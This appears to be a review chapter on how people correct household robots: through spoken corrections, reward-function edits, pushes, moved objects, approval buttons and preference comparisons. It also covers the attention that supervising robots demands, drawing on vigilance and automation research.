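This method is HG-DAgger, except that people correct the robot with sentences instead of arm movements. When someone corrected the robot aloud, its success rate rose by 25 to 50 percentage points at each stage of packing the bag. After retraining, its success rate without spoken corrections was still 20 to 45 points higher than at the start. The high-level policy had begun to issue its own corrections, such as "open the gripper wider" before a second attempt at a grasp.

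The bag task took about 2,000 short corrected segments over three rounds, roughly 5% of the number in the original training data. The corrections took little effort only because operators had already recorded 1,170 demonstrations by remote control. The low-level policy also limited the robot's performance. Even when a person chose every correction, the robot often failed, and Shi and colleagues concluded that further progress had to come from better low-level skills.

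*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses smaller units of language. Its model first predicts a short description of the next movement, such as "move arm forward", and then predicts the exact action from that description, the task and the camera image. To correct the robot, a person types a different description or presses a hotkey for a common one. The exact movement still depends on the scene. When the robot is holding a packet of oatmeal, for example, "move arm left" brings the packet over the bowl.

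The same study compared verbal corrections with takeovers, using 30 corrected episodes of each kind for each of eight tasks. Training on takeovers lowered one policy's average success rate from 25% to 13%, while training on verbal corrections raised another's from about 40% to about 63%. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the takeovers contained movements too unlike the policy's own. A verbal correction changes only which movement the policy carries out, so the policy has less to learn. The researchers also note that 30 episodes per task and a single round of training may have been too little for the takeovers to help.

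### Changing the plan

People correct a robot's movements with phrases like "move left", but they also object to what it is trying to do. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), a system from Physical Intelligence, puts a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) above a VLA. The upper model receives the user's words and the camera images and outputs a simple command for the VLA, sometimes with a spoken reply. It runs once a second, and immediately when the user speaks. If the robot has just picked up a bowl and the user says "that's not trash", the upper model can identify from the image what "that" refers to, and the robot puts the bowl back.

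The training data contained almost no real conversation. Shi and colleagues split remote-controlled demonstrations into skills lasting one to three seconds, such as picking up a piece of lettuce, and used another vision-language model to generate what a user might have said just before each skill. A version trained without these generated remarks ignored "this is not trash" and put pickles in a sandwich for a user who had ruled them out.

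The team tested Hi Robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task and an evaluator who did not know which system was running. On average, its commands matched the user's wishes and the scene over 40% more often than those of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. The same VLA without an upper model did not react to remarks during the task. When a human expert chose the commands, the VLA carried them out almost flawlessly, so most of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong command. The low-level skills had been the weak point in *Yell At Your Robot* a year earlier.

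Unlike that earlier system, Hi Robot as described does not save users' corrections for retraining, so it may obey "leave the rest" one day and still clear the whole table the next.

A new instruction may also come too late, because a robot that is halfway through the wrong task is in a situation its demonstrations did not cover. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation by giving robots the right instruction only after they had started on something else. One policy then completed the right task in 7% of episodes and another in 20%. When the robots first reversed their movements with the gripper open, then followed the new instruction, success rates rose to 91% and 100%. This would not help after a step that can't be reversed, such as pouring.

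### Changing what counts as a good result

An owner who tells her robot to keep her laptop dry does not want to repeat herself every morning. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from MIT and New York University, presents FLEX, a method that uses such remarks to edit the robot's reward function.

The reward function has two parts. One is a list of *features*, which are measurable quantities such as how close the arm comes to the laptop. The other is a weight for each feature, which sets how much it matters. Suppose a feature adds up how far the arm intrudes into a 40 cm zone around the laptop at each time step. A path with five steps at a distance of 30 cm scores 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the weight is −2, that path loses 1 point, while a path that stays outside the zone loses nothing. In FLEX, demonstrations set the weights and words change the list.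 A language model makes up to three kinds of edit after each correction:

- **Add.** The model checks whether the existing features already cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new one and writes the code to compute it. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" adds distance from the laptop.
- **Generalize.** The model infers the purpose of the correction and widens a feature to match, for example from laptops to all electronic devices.
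- **Mask.** The model goes through the features one by one and removes those that are irrelevant.

The edits run in this order so that the model can also widen or remove a feature it has just added. The MIT team's coffee example shows how they build on one another:

| Objects on the table | Correction | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl | "Go near the bowl" (the user wrongly thinks it matters) | Add the bowl |
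| Bowl and laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add the laptop |
| Bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Mask the bowl |
| Phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None |
| Phone only | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Generalize from the laptop to electronics |

The team first tested FLEX in a simple grid world, scoring paths from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in seven scenarios. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them scored as low as 0.43. The choice of scenarios partly explains these low scores, since they were designed to need different combinations of edits. A better comparison is with a single request to the same language model, GPT-4o, to rewrite the whole list. That method could make any edit, but it scored between 0.64 and 0.99.

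Individual edits still went wrong in 8.6% of trials for adding, 5.7% for generalizing and 3.8% for masking, with 105 trials of each. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six leads to at least one wrong edit.

Twelve people, five of them new to robots, then typed corrections of their own. Each person gave sequences of five corrections to FLEX and to two of the rival methods. They watched a simulated arm for safety and compared its path with a goal path that reflected a preference the researchers had chosen. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method on task performance, on understanding what they meant and on not changing things they wanted left alone. The difference between FLEX and the remove-only method was significant only for understanding. FLEX also had the highest average ratings for ease of use and collaboration, but those differences could be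 due to chance.

For the test on a physical arm, the team combined the participants' typed corrections with demonstrations that experts recorded on a Franka robot. FLEX learned the intended reward function by the end of the correction sequences. The method therefore worked with real people's wording and real arm movements, but the participants did not correct the physical arm themselves or see it respond.

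FLEX would also be harder to use in a real kitchen than in a test, because the researchers gave it a list of each object's properties, such as that a laptop is electronic, and it could generalize only along those properties. It also relies on the language model's common sense, which the team expects to fail for unusual preferences. If an owner wants coffee kept away from one wooden bowl for sentimental reasons, the robot might start avoiding all wooden objects.

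*OopsieRecover* has the person take over to correct the movement by hand and also describe the reason, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model turns both into a short program. One part, the gate, determines when the correction applies, such as while the robot is placing a mug. Another part penalises bad behaviour, such as tilting the mug, but only while the gate is open, so the correction need not affect the rest of the task.

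The system then checks that the program assigns a higher cost to the recorded moments before the takeover than to the person's correction. If the program doesn't, the model revises it. In use, the unchanged VLA proposes several movements, and the system chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost.

In simulation, this raised success at placing a coffee mug to 84% after eight corrections, compared with 28% for a version of HG-DAgger. On a real arm, with three to six corrections per task, the robot completed an average of 61.0% of the stages of three tasks, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In another simulated test, the team used one correction about hitting a coffee machine's steam handle, then deliberately drove the arm towards the handle in ten new scenes. The system prevented the collision every time. But the test had no scenes in which the arm was behaving well, so it doesn't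 show how often the gate would open unnecessarily. No experiment left out the spoken explanations, so it is unclear how much they added to the takeovers.

### Why a policy may ignore the words

Simply adding the correction to a VLA's instruction is unlikely to work, because most policies have learned only from task instructions, such as "put the milk in the basket". Nothing in their training data connects a correction like "push right, slightly" to a movement.

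*RoboThink* shows that correcting a robot in words can make it perform worse. Zhang and colleagues added a small unknown error to every movement command of a simulated robot, which pulled its arm off course. An AI agent compared the commanded movements with the actual ones and estimated how to compensate. With a different random error in each episode, the robot's policy succeeded 42% of the time without feedback, but only 16% of the time when the researchers appended the agent's feedback to the instruction. The policy's movements changed in the same way even when the feedback described the opposite error, so it was reacting to the presence of extra text rather than to its content.

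The researchers then trained the part of the policy that produces movements to use the feedback. The training data came from 840 episodes in which the system had adjusted the robot's planned movements according to the agent's estimates. In about half of the training examples, they substituted feedback about a different error and the movement that would correct it. Because the same scene appeared with different feedback and different correct movements, the policy could not do well without using the text.

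After this training, feedback raised success to 84%. Without the text, a policy trained on a smaller set of the adjusted movements succeeded only 22% of the time. Adding the swapped examples to the smaller set raised success from 56% to 80%. But when the arm had no error to correct, success fell from 96% to 89%, partly because the agent sometimes raised false alarms.

An AI agent gave all this feedback, and a fixed template turned its estimates into stock phrases before the policy received them. Some of these phrases told the robot to undo its wrist rotation, using the words "roll negative moderately". The experiment shows that a policy can use feedback in this form, but not what people say or whether a policy could use their words.

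In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) report that task instructions with nearly the same meaning can produce very different behaviour, and that no wording will bring out a skill the VLA lacks. Their system tries 16 variations on a sequence of instructions, keeps the one that most improves the VLA's success, and trains a separate model to produce such instructions as the scene changes. With one VLA, this raised success at sorting cubes on a real arm from 40% to 77% without changing the VLA.

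Rewording can also make a robot worse, so the system rewords an instruction only when it predicts that doing so will help. At first, the system reworded 61% of the instructions that it should have left alone on the real arm. Jeong and colleagues then collected test cases in which rewording did harm, and set the threshold for rewording high enough that the system would leave about 90% of them alone. The error rate fell to 2% on the real arm, and from 39% to 9% in simulation. The method's guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the test cases.

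People cannot be expected to run such a search in their heads while a robot is making a mistake, but a model between the person and the policy can do some of the translating. In *RoboThink*, one policy succeeded 51% of the time when given indirect requests such as "the stove needs to be on now", and 73% of the time when the AI agent rewrote them as plain commands.

### What speech leaves out

The main advantage of speech is that it takes no skill at the controls. The people who corrected the robot in *Yell At Your Robot* had no background in computer science or robotics. But they had also recorded the demonstrations by remote control, so they knew the robot and, unlike a new owner, probably had a good idea of which phrases it would respond to.

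Words are also vague about distance. "A bit to the left" could mean five millimetres or five centimetres. In *RT-H*, a typed "move arm left" contains no distance, so the person has to change or cancel it when the arm has gone far enough. *RoboThink* gives "slightly" a fixed numerical size, but the person who says it probably hasn't measured anything. FLEX ignores the amount. It treats "stay even further away from the laptop" as a remark about which objects matter, and the laptop is already on its list. People can also get the direction wrong. When Belkhale and colleagues asked people to describe recorded arm movements, the descriptions often had the wrong direction because of the camera angle.

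Force is even harder to correct in words, because few people could judge, for example, that a robot should apply four newtons less. With the handle that Xu and colleagues used, a person could adjust the force by feel, without knowing the number. The correction programs in *OopsieRecover* describe where things are and how they move, but do not explicitly represent contact forces.

Correcting a robot by speech is also slower than taking over, because after the person notices the problem, the correction takes time to say and process. In *Yell At Your Robot*, the person first had to stop the robot. In *RoboThink*, each call to the AI agent took about eight seconds, during which the robot stood still. Such delays are acceptable when a shirt is on the wrong pile, but not when a glass is slipping out of the gripper. If a mistake would be irreversible, it is best to speak before it happens. People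 making trail mix with the robot, for example, told it to adjust the scoop or the bag before it poured nuts on the table.

That works only if the person can foresee the mistake. In the coffee example, the phone is at first so close to the laptop that a path around the laptop also avoids the phone. The user sees the cup pass safely and says "Good", although the robot's reward function does not include the phone. The user has no reason to correct the robot until the laptop is gone and the cup passes over the phone.

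## Pushing the robot, moving objects and pressing approval buttons

People can push a robot's arm aside or press a "bad job" button faster than they can explain what is wrong, but neither action explains the problem to the robot. An owner who says "keep the coffee away from the laptop" tells the robot that the laptop matters. If she drags the arm away instead, several things change at once, and the robot has to work out which ones she cared about.

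### Turning a push into a new reward function

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat a push as evidence that the robot's reward function is wrong. The reward function consists of weighted features, as in FLEX, but here the robot already has the features and uses pushes to adjust the weights during the task:

1. A person pushes the arm, which gives way like a spring.
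2. The robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and assumes that the person wanted this new path.
3. It adds up each feature along both paths and shifts the weights by the difference.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and carries on.

The update in step 3 is

new weights = old weights + α × (features of corrected path − features of original path),

where α sets how much the robot learns from one push. Bajcsy and colleagues derive this rule from the choice model, with an added penalty for the effort of pushing. They simplify the calculation so that the robot can do it while moving.

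Suppose the robot is carrying a cup past a laptop near the edge of a table. One feature measures how far the path enters a zone around the laptop, and another does the same for a zone along the edge. Both features start with a weight of zero. The owner drags the arm away from the laptop, which also moves it away from the edge.

| Feature | Original path | Corrected path | Difference | New weight (α = 0.5) |
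|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the laptop | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Closeness to the table edge | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.75 |

The robot now avoids the laptop, as she wanted. But it has also learned that being near the edge is three-quarters as bad as being near the laptop, so it will keep avoiding the edge after she puts the laptop away.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people, all with technical backgrounds, who corrected a seven-jointed arm when it tilted a cup, carried it too high, or moved it over a laptop. People used significantly less force and spent less time pushing than with an arm that gave way and then returned to its original path. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other. They did not find the learning robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push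 it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode".

The experiment avoided the problem with the table edge. In each task, the robot could learn only the weight for the feature that the researchers had asked people to correct. A push away from the laptop therefore could not teach the robot anything about the edge.

### One feature at a time

A simple remedy is to update only the feature that changed the most. In the example, closeness to the laptop changed by 2.0 and closeness to the edge by 1.5, so the laptop's weight becomes −1.0 and the edge's stays at zero. If the owner also cares about the edge, she can teach that with another push. The rule fails when the largest change is unintended. If the drag had moved the arm further from the edge than from the laptop, the robot would have learned only about the edge.

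Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) compared the two rules in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. They first simulated a person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards themselves by accident. This person had to correct the robot for an average of 5.2 time steps when each push changed all the weights, and 3.6 when each push changed only one.

Twelve people then corrected a real arm. When both the height and the tilt of the cup were wrong, changing one weight at a time gave a more accurate reward function. When only the height was wrong, the robot using this method learned the tilt more accurately but the height less accurately, which surprised the researchers. In both tasks the robot made fewer changes in the wrong direction. People felt less need to undo what it had learned, but they did not push for less time or with less force.

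### Teaching the robot a new feature

Neither rule works if the laptop is not on the robot's list of features. The robot may then attribute the push to a feature it does have, such as the table edge. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL; Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) lets people add the missing feature. The robot first estimates the rationality parameter β from the push. A low β would normally mean that the person chooses carelessly, but in FERL the robot takes it as a sign that its features cannot explain a sensible correction, and asks for help.

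The person responds with *feature traces*, short movements that start where the feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach the robot about the laptop, she places the gripper above it and leads the arm away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. A neural network learns a score between 0 and 1 that falls along each trace. It learns from every pair of moments in a trace, because the earlier moment should score higher. A trace with 39 recorded moments, the average in one experiment, provides 741 comparisons. The robot then adds the new feature to its list and uses the original push to set its weight.

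Traces worked better than full demonstrations in three tasks on a real arm. With equal numbers of traces and demonstrations, FERL's reward function was closer to the intended one, even though the demonstrations contained more recorded moments. Bobu and colleagues suggest that this is because the robot has to learn both what matters and how to balance it from the same demonstration. Traces also cover bad positions, such as directly above the laptop, which a good demonstration would avoid. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer paper on FERL, combines the two methods by having people teach each feature with traces and then demonstrate how to balance the features.

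Because of the pandemic, the user study took place in a simulator. Twelve people dragged a virtual arm with a cursor, giving ten traces for each of three features. The robot learned these features far better than chance, and not significantly worse than it did from the researchers' own traces. But all the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. People at home would first have to work out what had bothered them. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they might not know how to trace something as abstract as comfort.

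### Moving the objects instead of the arm

A trace can be as ambiguous as a push. If a cup stands beside the laptop, leading the arm away from one also leads it away from the other. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), also the source of the laptop and table edge example, suggests changing the scene instead. In the paper's method, FERRET, the robot repeats the same path while the person moves objects until that path is acceptable. The arm's speed, posture and route stay the same, so none of them can explain why the path became acceptable. If the person moves the laptop and leaves the cup, the laptop was presumably the problem.

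Some ambiguity remains, because sliding the laptop out of the way also changes its distance from the cup and from the table edge. The robot could still conclude that the laptop and the cup should not be next to each other. The method is most useful for separating preferences about objects from preferences about how the arm moves.

Ngui and colleagues built a system for collecting both kinds of trace in extended reality, with a virtual robot that cannot damage anything. Users can also change objects there, for example by swapping an empty cup for a full one. The researchers compared FERL with two kinds of model of their own. The *relational model* scores each object separately, using measurements the designers chose, such as the gripper's distance from each object. The *graph model*, tested in two variants, takes the layout of the scene as input and learns which relations matter, including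 those between objects.

| What the robot should learn | What moved during teaching | FERL | Relational model | Graph models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Arm | Learned it | Learned it | Learned it, one variant only with more data |
| Avoid the laptop | Laptop | Learned only small areas over the laptop | Learned it | Avoided too wide an area |
| Avoid the laptop but not the cup beside it | Arm | Failed | Failed | Failed |
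| Avoid the laptop but not the cup beside it | Laptop | Failed | Came close | Avoided too wide an area |
| Avoid the laptop only with an open cup | Arm | Did not distinguish open from closed | Less accurate than the graph models with a closed cup | Almost no error with a closed cup |

The scenario with the cup beside the laptop provides the best evidence for moving objects as a form of feedback. When the correction was a movement of the robot's arm, every model learned to avoid the place where the laptop and cup had originally stood. The relational model learned roughly the right thing when the laptop was moved instead, but FERL could not benefit because its input contained too little information about the scene. The scenario with the open cup used only arm movements, so it tests the models but not the use of object movements as feedback.

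The researchers generated all the traces themselves and have not yet done a user study. Their results show that a robot can learn from well-chosen changes to a scene, but not that ordinary users would make them. Someone who sees a robot arm pass over her laptop may prefer to push the arm away rather than rearrange her desk while the robot repeats the mistake.

### Approval buttons

A button press is even less specific than a push, because it doesn't indicate a better movement. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2022) says that clicker training for animals inspired the first systems to learn from such ratings. These systems used the person's rating as the reward in reinforcement learning.

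A framework called TAMER learns to predict how a person would rate each action in each situation, and the robot takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Unlike typical reinforcement learning, TAMER doesn't add up rewards over time, on the assumption that people already consider an action's later consequences when they rate it.

But the same action can get different ratings at different times. Suppose Memo usually drops towels on the floor. The first time it stacks one, slightly crooked, its owner presses "good job". A month later, when Memo usually stacks towels straight, the owner presses "bad job" for a crooked one. If the robot treats both ratings as judgments of the action alone, they cancel out.

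*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) showed that people's ratings depend on what the robot currently does. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), people in the experiment rated a series of policies designed to be good, average or bad, and their ratings depended on the quality of the policies they had seen before. The 2017 paper therefore introduced COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which treats a rating as a measure of how much better or worse an action is than what the robot usually does.

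If a crooked towel is worth 0.5 and a dropped one 0, the owner's first rating corresponds to an advantage of +0.5. Once the robot normally earns 1 for a straight towel, a crooked one has an advantage of −0.5, so the two ratings no longer conflict. COACH applies each rating directly to the policy, making the action more likely after a positive rating and less likely after a negative one. The researchers used it to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. A later version, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), learned from raw images in the video game Minecraft.

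But people may not rate actions the way COACH assumes. Some might judge the immediate result, and others whether the action was the right one. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave suboptimally with either kind of rating, and even when people rate the advantage, as it assumes. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges with all three kinds of rating. This matters for a household robot, which has to learn from people before anyone knows how they use the button.

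A button can also complement takeovers. In Chisari and colleagues' system, everything the robot does counts as good by default. If a movement goes slightly wrong, the person corrects it with a gamepad. If it goes so wrong that the person can't easily correct it, they press a button, and the robot learns nothing from what follows until they press it again. As in Sirius, the corrections get extra weight in training. With both kinds of feedback, a real arm learned manipulation tasks from camera images in less than an hour of training. The button is useful here because the person only needs to know that the robot has gone wrong.

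### Comparing attempts

A person can watch two attempts and say which is better, which is often easier than scoring one. But a single overall verdict can hide a disagreement about what "better" means. Suppose a robot folds shorts quickly but crookedly in one recording and slowly but straight in another, and two people disagree about which is better. If the robot learns a single score from both answers, it has no basis for ranking either recording higher, even though the two people may agree about which was faster and which was straighter.

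*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets people name the qualities they are comparing. A person might write "speed" and "alignment" and pick a winner for each. A reward model then learns to score a whole recording on any quality described in words. Because it starts from a pretrained vision-language model, it can use the similarity between labels such as "speed" and "fast".

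The policy trains on all the recordings, each labelled with its score for each quality. In use, the robot aims for high scores on all of them, but users can set different scores to change its behaviour without retraining. In one simulated task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the original data contained only fast movements to the left peg and slow ones to the right. Keeping speed and destination separate allowed the policy to combine them in a way that was not in the data.

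This approach did 38 percentage points better than methods that used only success labels or overall comparisons, across four real and two simulated tasks that included folding shorts and setting a table. It suits periodic retraining better than correcting the robot on the spot, because people have to watch two full recordings and answer several questions about them.

### How far one rejection should reach

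A rejection is harder to interpret when the person does not say what was wrong. *CRAFT*, a November 2026 study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, describes a robot that puts a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table. The person says, "Not there." She may want drinks kept away from the laptop or from the edge. Once the laptop has moved to the middle of the table, the original spot is acceptable under the first rule but not the second.

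The rejection does not show which rule is right, because both rules predict it. In the team's model, a rule that predicts the person's verdict correctly has a likelihood of 0.95, and one that gets it wrong has 0.05. After "Not there", both rules have a likelihood of 0.95, so the odds between them do not change. If the robot later uses the original spot with the laptop elsewhere and the person accepts it, the odds become 19 to 1 in favour of the laptop rule. The robot needs a different situation to find out what the first correction meant, unless it asks or the person gives a reason.

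Zhang and colleagues call the range of situations to which a correction applies its *reach*. Their method, the scope ladder, combines three ways of predicting whether an action will be acceptable:

- **Memory** looks up the most similar past cases.
- **Rules** come from a list of about 1,800 candidates, such as choosing the nearest object or avoiding crowded spots. Each verdict makes some rules more probable and others less.
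- **A simple statistical model** covers preferences that none of the rules can express.

If the robot has already received a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical situation, it follows that verdict. Otherwise, the ladder averages the three predictions, giving more weight to the predictors that did well on earlier verdicts. The robot acts only if an action seems more likely than not to be acceptable. When it is unsure, it can also ask up to three questions, if it is allowed to.

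The main test used 150 simulated sites and scored +1 for an acceptable action, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for holding off. Without asking questions, the ladder averaged 0.56 per job in new situations, while memory alone averaged 0.49. When situations often repeated, the scores were 0.65 and 0.60. A robot that knew the true rule would have scored about 0.86, so one-word verdicts still left much of the rule unlearned.

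The team also ran a simulated robot that pushed objects around a table. They compared the ladder with an agent built on a frontier language model, gpt-6.1-sol, and with an adapted version of CarryOn, a system that keeps written memories of users and scenes. In both comparisons, the rule changed without warning in half of the runs.

| | Accepted jobs (of 120) | Wrong actions attempted | Optional questions | Accepted jobs after a rule change (of 30) |
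|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope ladder, first comparison | 96 | 13 | 6 | 21 |
| Language-model agent | 94 | 9 | 11 | 23 |
| Scope ladder, second comparison | 96 | 12 | 7 | 17 |
| CarryOn, adapted | 90 | 9 | 17 | 22 |

The ladder asked fewer questions, but the two language-model systems made fewer mistakes and handled the rule change better. They lost seven and nine jobs because they took longer than a minute to decide, so with a faster language model they might have outperformed the ladder. Each comparison covered only six pairs of runs, too few to establish which system is better.

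Changing rules are a particular problem for a method that relies on its memory. In the main test, the ladder did slightly worse than memory alone (0.30 against 0.32) when situations repeated after a rule change and the robot could not ask. It helped a little to delete old approvals that conflicted with a new rejection. People do change their minds about where things belong, and they may also say "Not there" by mistake, which the simulated person in these experiments never did.

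### Getting people to keep pressing

All of these methods need people to keep responding. *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026) describes an experiment on whether a robot can prompt people to give more feedback. Seventy-one participants each played six games of Space Invaders with a small humanoid robot called Nao. Each participant controlled one spaceship and the robot controlled another. Participants pressed the up arrow for "good job" and the down arrow for "bad job".

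People gave an average of eight ratings a minute, but the median was four, and some people gave none. About 84% of the ratings were positive. There is weak evidence that people gave ratings less often as the session went on. The rate varied between games overall, but no two games differed significantly. The clearest sign of a decline is that people gave ratings at a rate of 14 a minute in the ten seconds after the second reminder, compared with 20 a minute after the first.

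The robot gave one reminder in the third game and one in the fourth. For half the participants, the reminder came just before the robot did something new, crossing the screen to help shoot the enemies on their side. For the others, it came after the robot had gone back. People gave ratings at a rate of 22 a minute in the ten seconds after an early reminder, compared with 12 after a late one. They also gave their first rating sooner, after 3.2 seconds instead of 6.4.

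Part of this difference might reflect the new behaviour, which people who got the early reminder were about to see. Candon therefore also compared the two groups at the moment of the early reminder, when the robot was doing the same thing in both. The group that heard the reminder gave 22 ratings a minute, and the other group gave 7. The reminder itself evidently had an effect, but a brief one, since its timing made no significant difference to the number of ratings over whole games.

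The wording of the robot's reminder changed people's opinions of the robot but not how often they rated it. The robot told some people, "Remember to give feedback so we are a better team!", and spoke to others of becoming "a better player". People who heard the team version found the robot less annoying and more proficient, and were more confident that their feedback was helpful.

The two timing groups already differed in the first two games, before any reminders, so the analysis adjusted for factors such as how much feedback people gave in the tutorial. The study counted ratings but did not measure how useful they were. Participants also never saw a rating change the robot's behaviour, and the experimenter had told them it would not change during the games. People whose robot visibly improves might keep giving ratings for longer, or stop sooner because they have less to complain about.

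## What watching and correcting robots costs the supervisor

Sunday reports that nobody steered Memo for 99.8% of its working time, but that figure doesn't count any time people spent watching in case they had to take over. A supervisor who watches the robot fold flawlessly for an hour has still spent an hour on it, even though the log records no interventions.

Supervising a robot costs a person attention in four ways, and each needs its own measure.

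| Cost | Example with a laundry robot | Common measures |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Looking for the one sleeve that catches | Time on watch, share of problems missed |
| Correcting | Moving the sleeve clear with a controller | Takeovers per hour or kilometre, share of time under human control |
| Switching | Leaving one robot's shirt to deal with another robot's jam | Time lost and errors made after each switch |
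| Recovering awareness | Working out what the robot was doing and what it is holding | Reaction time, time until the person's control is steady |

### Why counting takeovers is not enough

Robot makers mostly report the measures in the second row, because a robot can log them automatically. Suppose two supervisors each take over twice an hour for 30 seconds at a time, so each controls the robot for one minute in 60, or 1.7% of the time. One has to watch for the whole hour to notice trouble, while the other does paperwork until an alarm rings. The first gives the robot 60 times as much attention, although both have the same takeover count.

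Counting corrections also treats them all as equally tiring. The humanoid takeovers in *ROVE* needed two people and a motion-capture suit, while a person using *RT-H* could press a hotkey. In *AURA*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) tried to make each correction of a sidewalk robot easier. They argue that remote driving by joystick is tiring because the person has to make small steering decisions as often as the robot's own software does. In their system, the person types a short instruction, draws a rough path on the camera image or sets an arrow for speed and direction, and a VLA does the steering. They report over 44% fewer takeovers under similar conditions, and more than 70% less human operation than the comparison methods required.

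Researchers usually find out how demanding the work feels by asking the people who do it. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how badly they think they performed. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, they choose the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it was chosen.

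A supervisor who has just watched a robot for an hour might answer like this:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Frustration | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Time pressure | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Performance | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 960, and dividing by 15 gives a workload of 64. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take a plain average, which here is 47.5, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. People normally fill in the questionnaire after the task, so it relies on memory and can't show when the work became hard. But it does measure the strain of an hour in which nothing happened, when the number of takeovers would be zero.

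### Watching for rare mistakes

People quickly get worse at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth's 1948 paper *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* grew out of concern about wartime radar operators who missed signals. In his experiment, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one per second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, and 28% by the end of two hours. The decline did not appear when people worked for half an hour and then rested for half an hour.

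In a 2008 review, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued against blaming this on boredom or laziness. People who sit still and watch for rare events tend to report high workload on the NASA-TLX, along with more stress than before they started.

Mackworth's percentages do not carry over to robots, because a dropped shirt is easier to see than a double jump on a dial. An experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) is closer to a supervisor's situation. People used a simple flight simulator in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines and corrected faults. The system sometimes failed to correct a fault, and people had to notice. They caught about a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it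 alternated between high and low. In a further experiment, people who had only to monitor the system caught nearly all of its failures.

This last result suggests that competing work matters at least as much as the passing of time. A professional supervisor with a single screen may do well for a while. The owner of a household robot, who bought it so she could do something else, is much more like the people who were steering and managing fuel. She also has little reason to keep checking a robot that works equally well every day.

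There is less evidence about where people look when they watch robots. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) tracked the eyes of 12 people with no experience with the tool as they watched eight minutes of recorded video. The video showed two mobile robots doing separate jobs in a kitchen, a living room or a hallway. Three cameras filmed each robot, so the screen showed six views. Afterwards, the participants replayed some of the moments when their eyes had moved and explained why.

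The researchers calculated how strongly each activity attracted attention. If a robot spends 10% of its time gripping things, but 20% of people's glances over from the other robot occur during gripping, then gripping scores 2. A score of 1 means people looked over no more often than chance would predict. Fine movements of the arm and gripper scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1.

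That pattern is reasonable when a robot is standing still because it is waiting, but not when it is stuck. One participant reported being bored when a robot got stuck and interested again as soon as it seemed to have discovered a new object. Others realised during the replay that they had stopped paying attention when a scene became predictable. If supervisors behave the same way at work, they will tend to look away from some of the robots that need help.

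Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether attention declined over time, and eight minutes would be a short test of that. They also told participants to talk to the robots to keep them focused, which may have changed where the participants looked. People who watched the same type of scene agreed fairly well about which actions drew their eyes, scoring 0.54 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), compared with 0.24 for all 12 participants together. The robots' actions therefore seem to influence a supervisor's attention considerably, though only four people watched each type of scene, and each participant saw a different pair of clips.

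### The job that automation leaves behind

Better robots need fewer corrections, which would seem to make the supervisor's job easier. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the opposite can happen. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is mainly watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Her argument against this arrangement runs roughly as follows:

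1. People cannot watch effectively for long when almost nothing happens.
2. Skill at the controls fades without practice, and an operator of a reliable system gets little practice.
3. Operators who control a process by hand know its current state because they have been acting on it. Those who only watch have to work it out when the alarm goes off.
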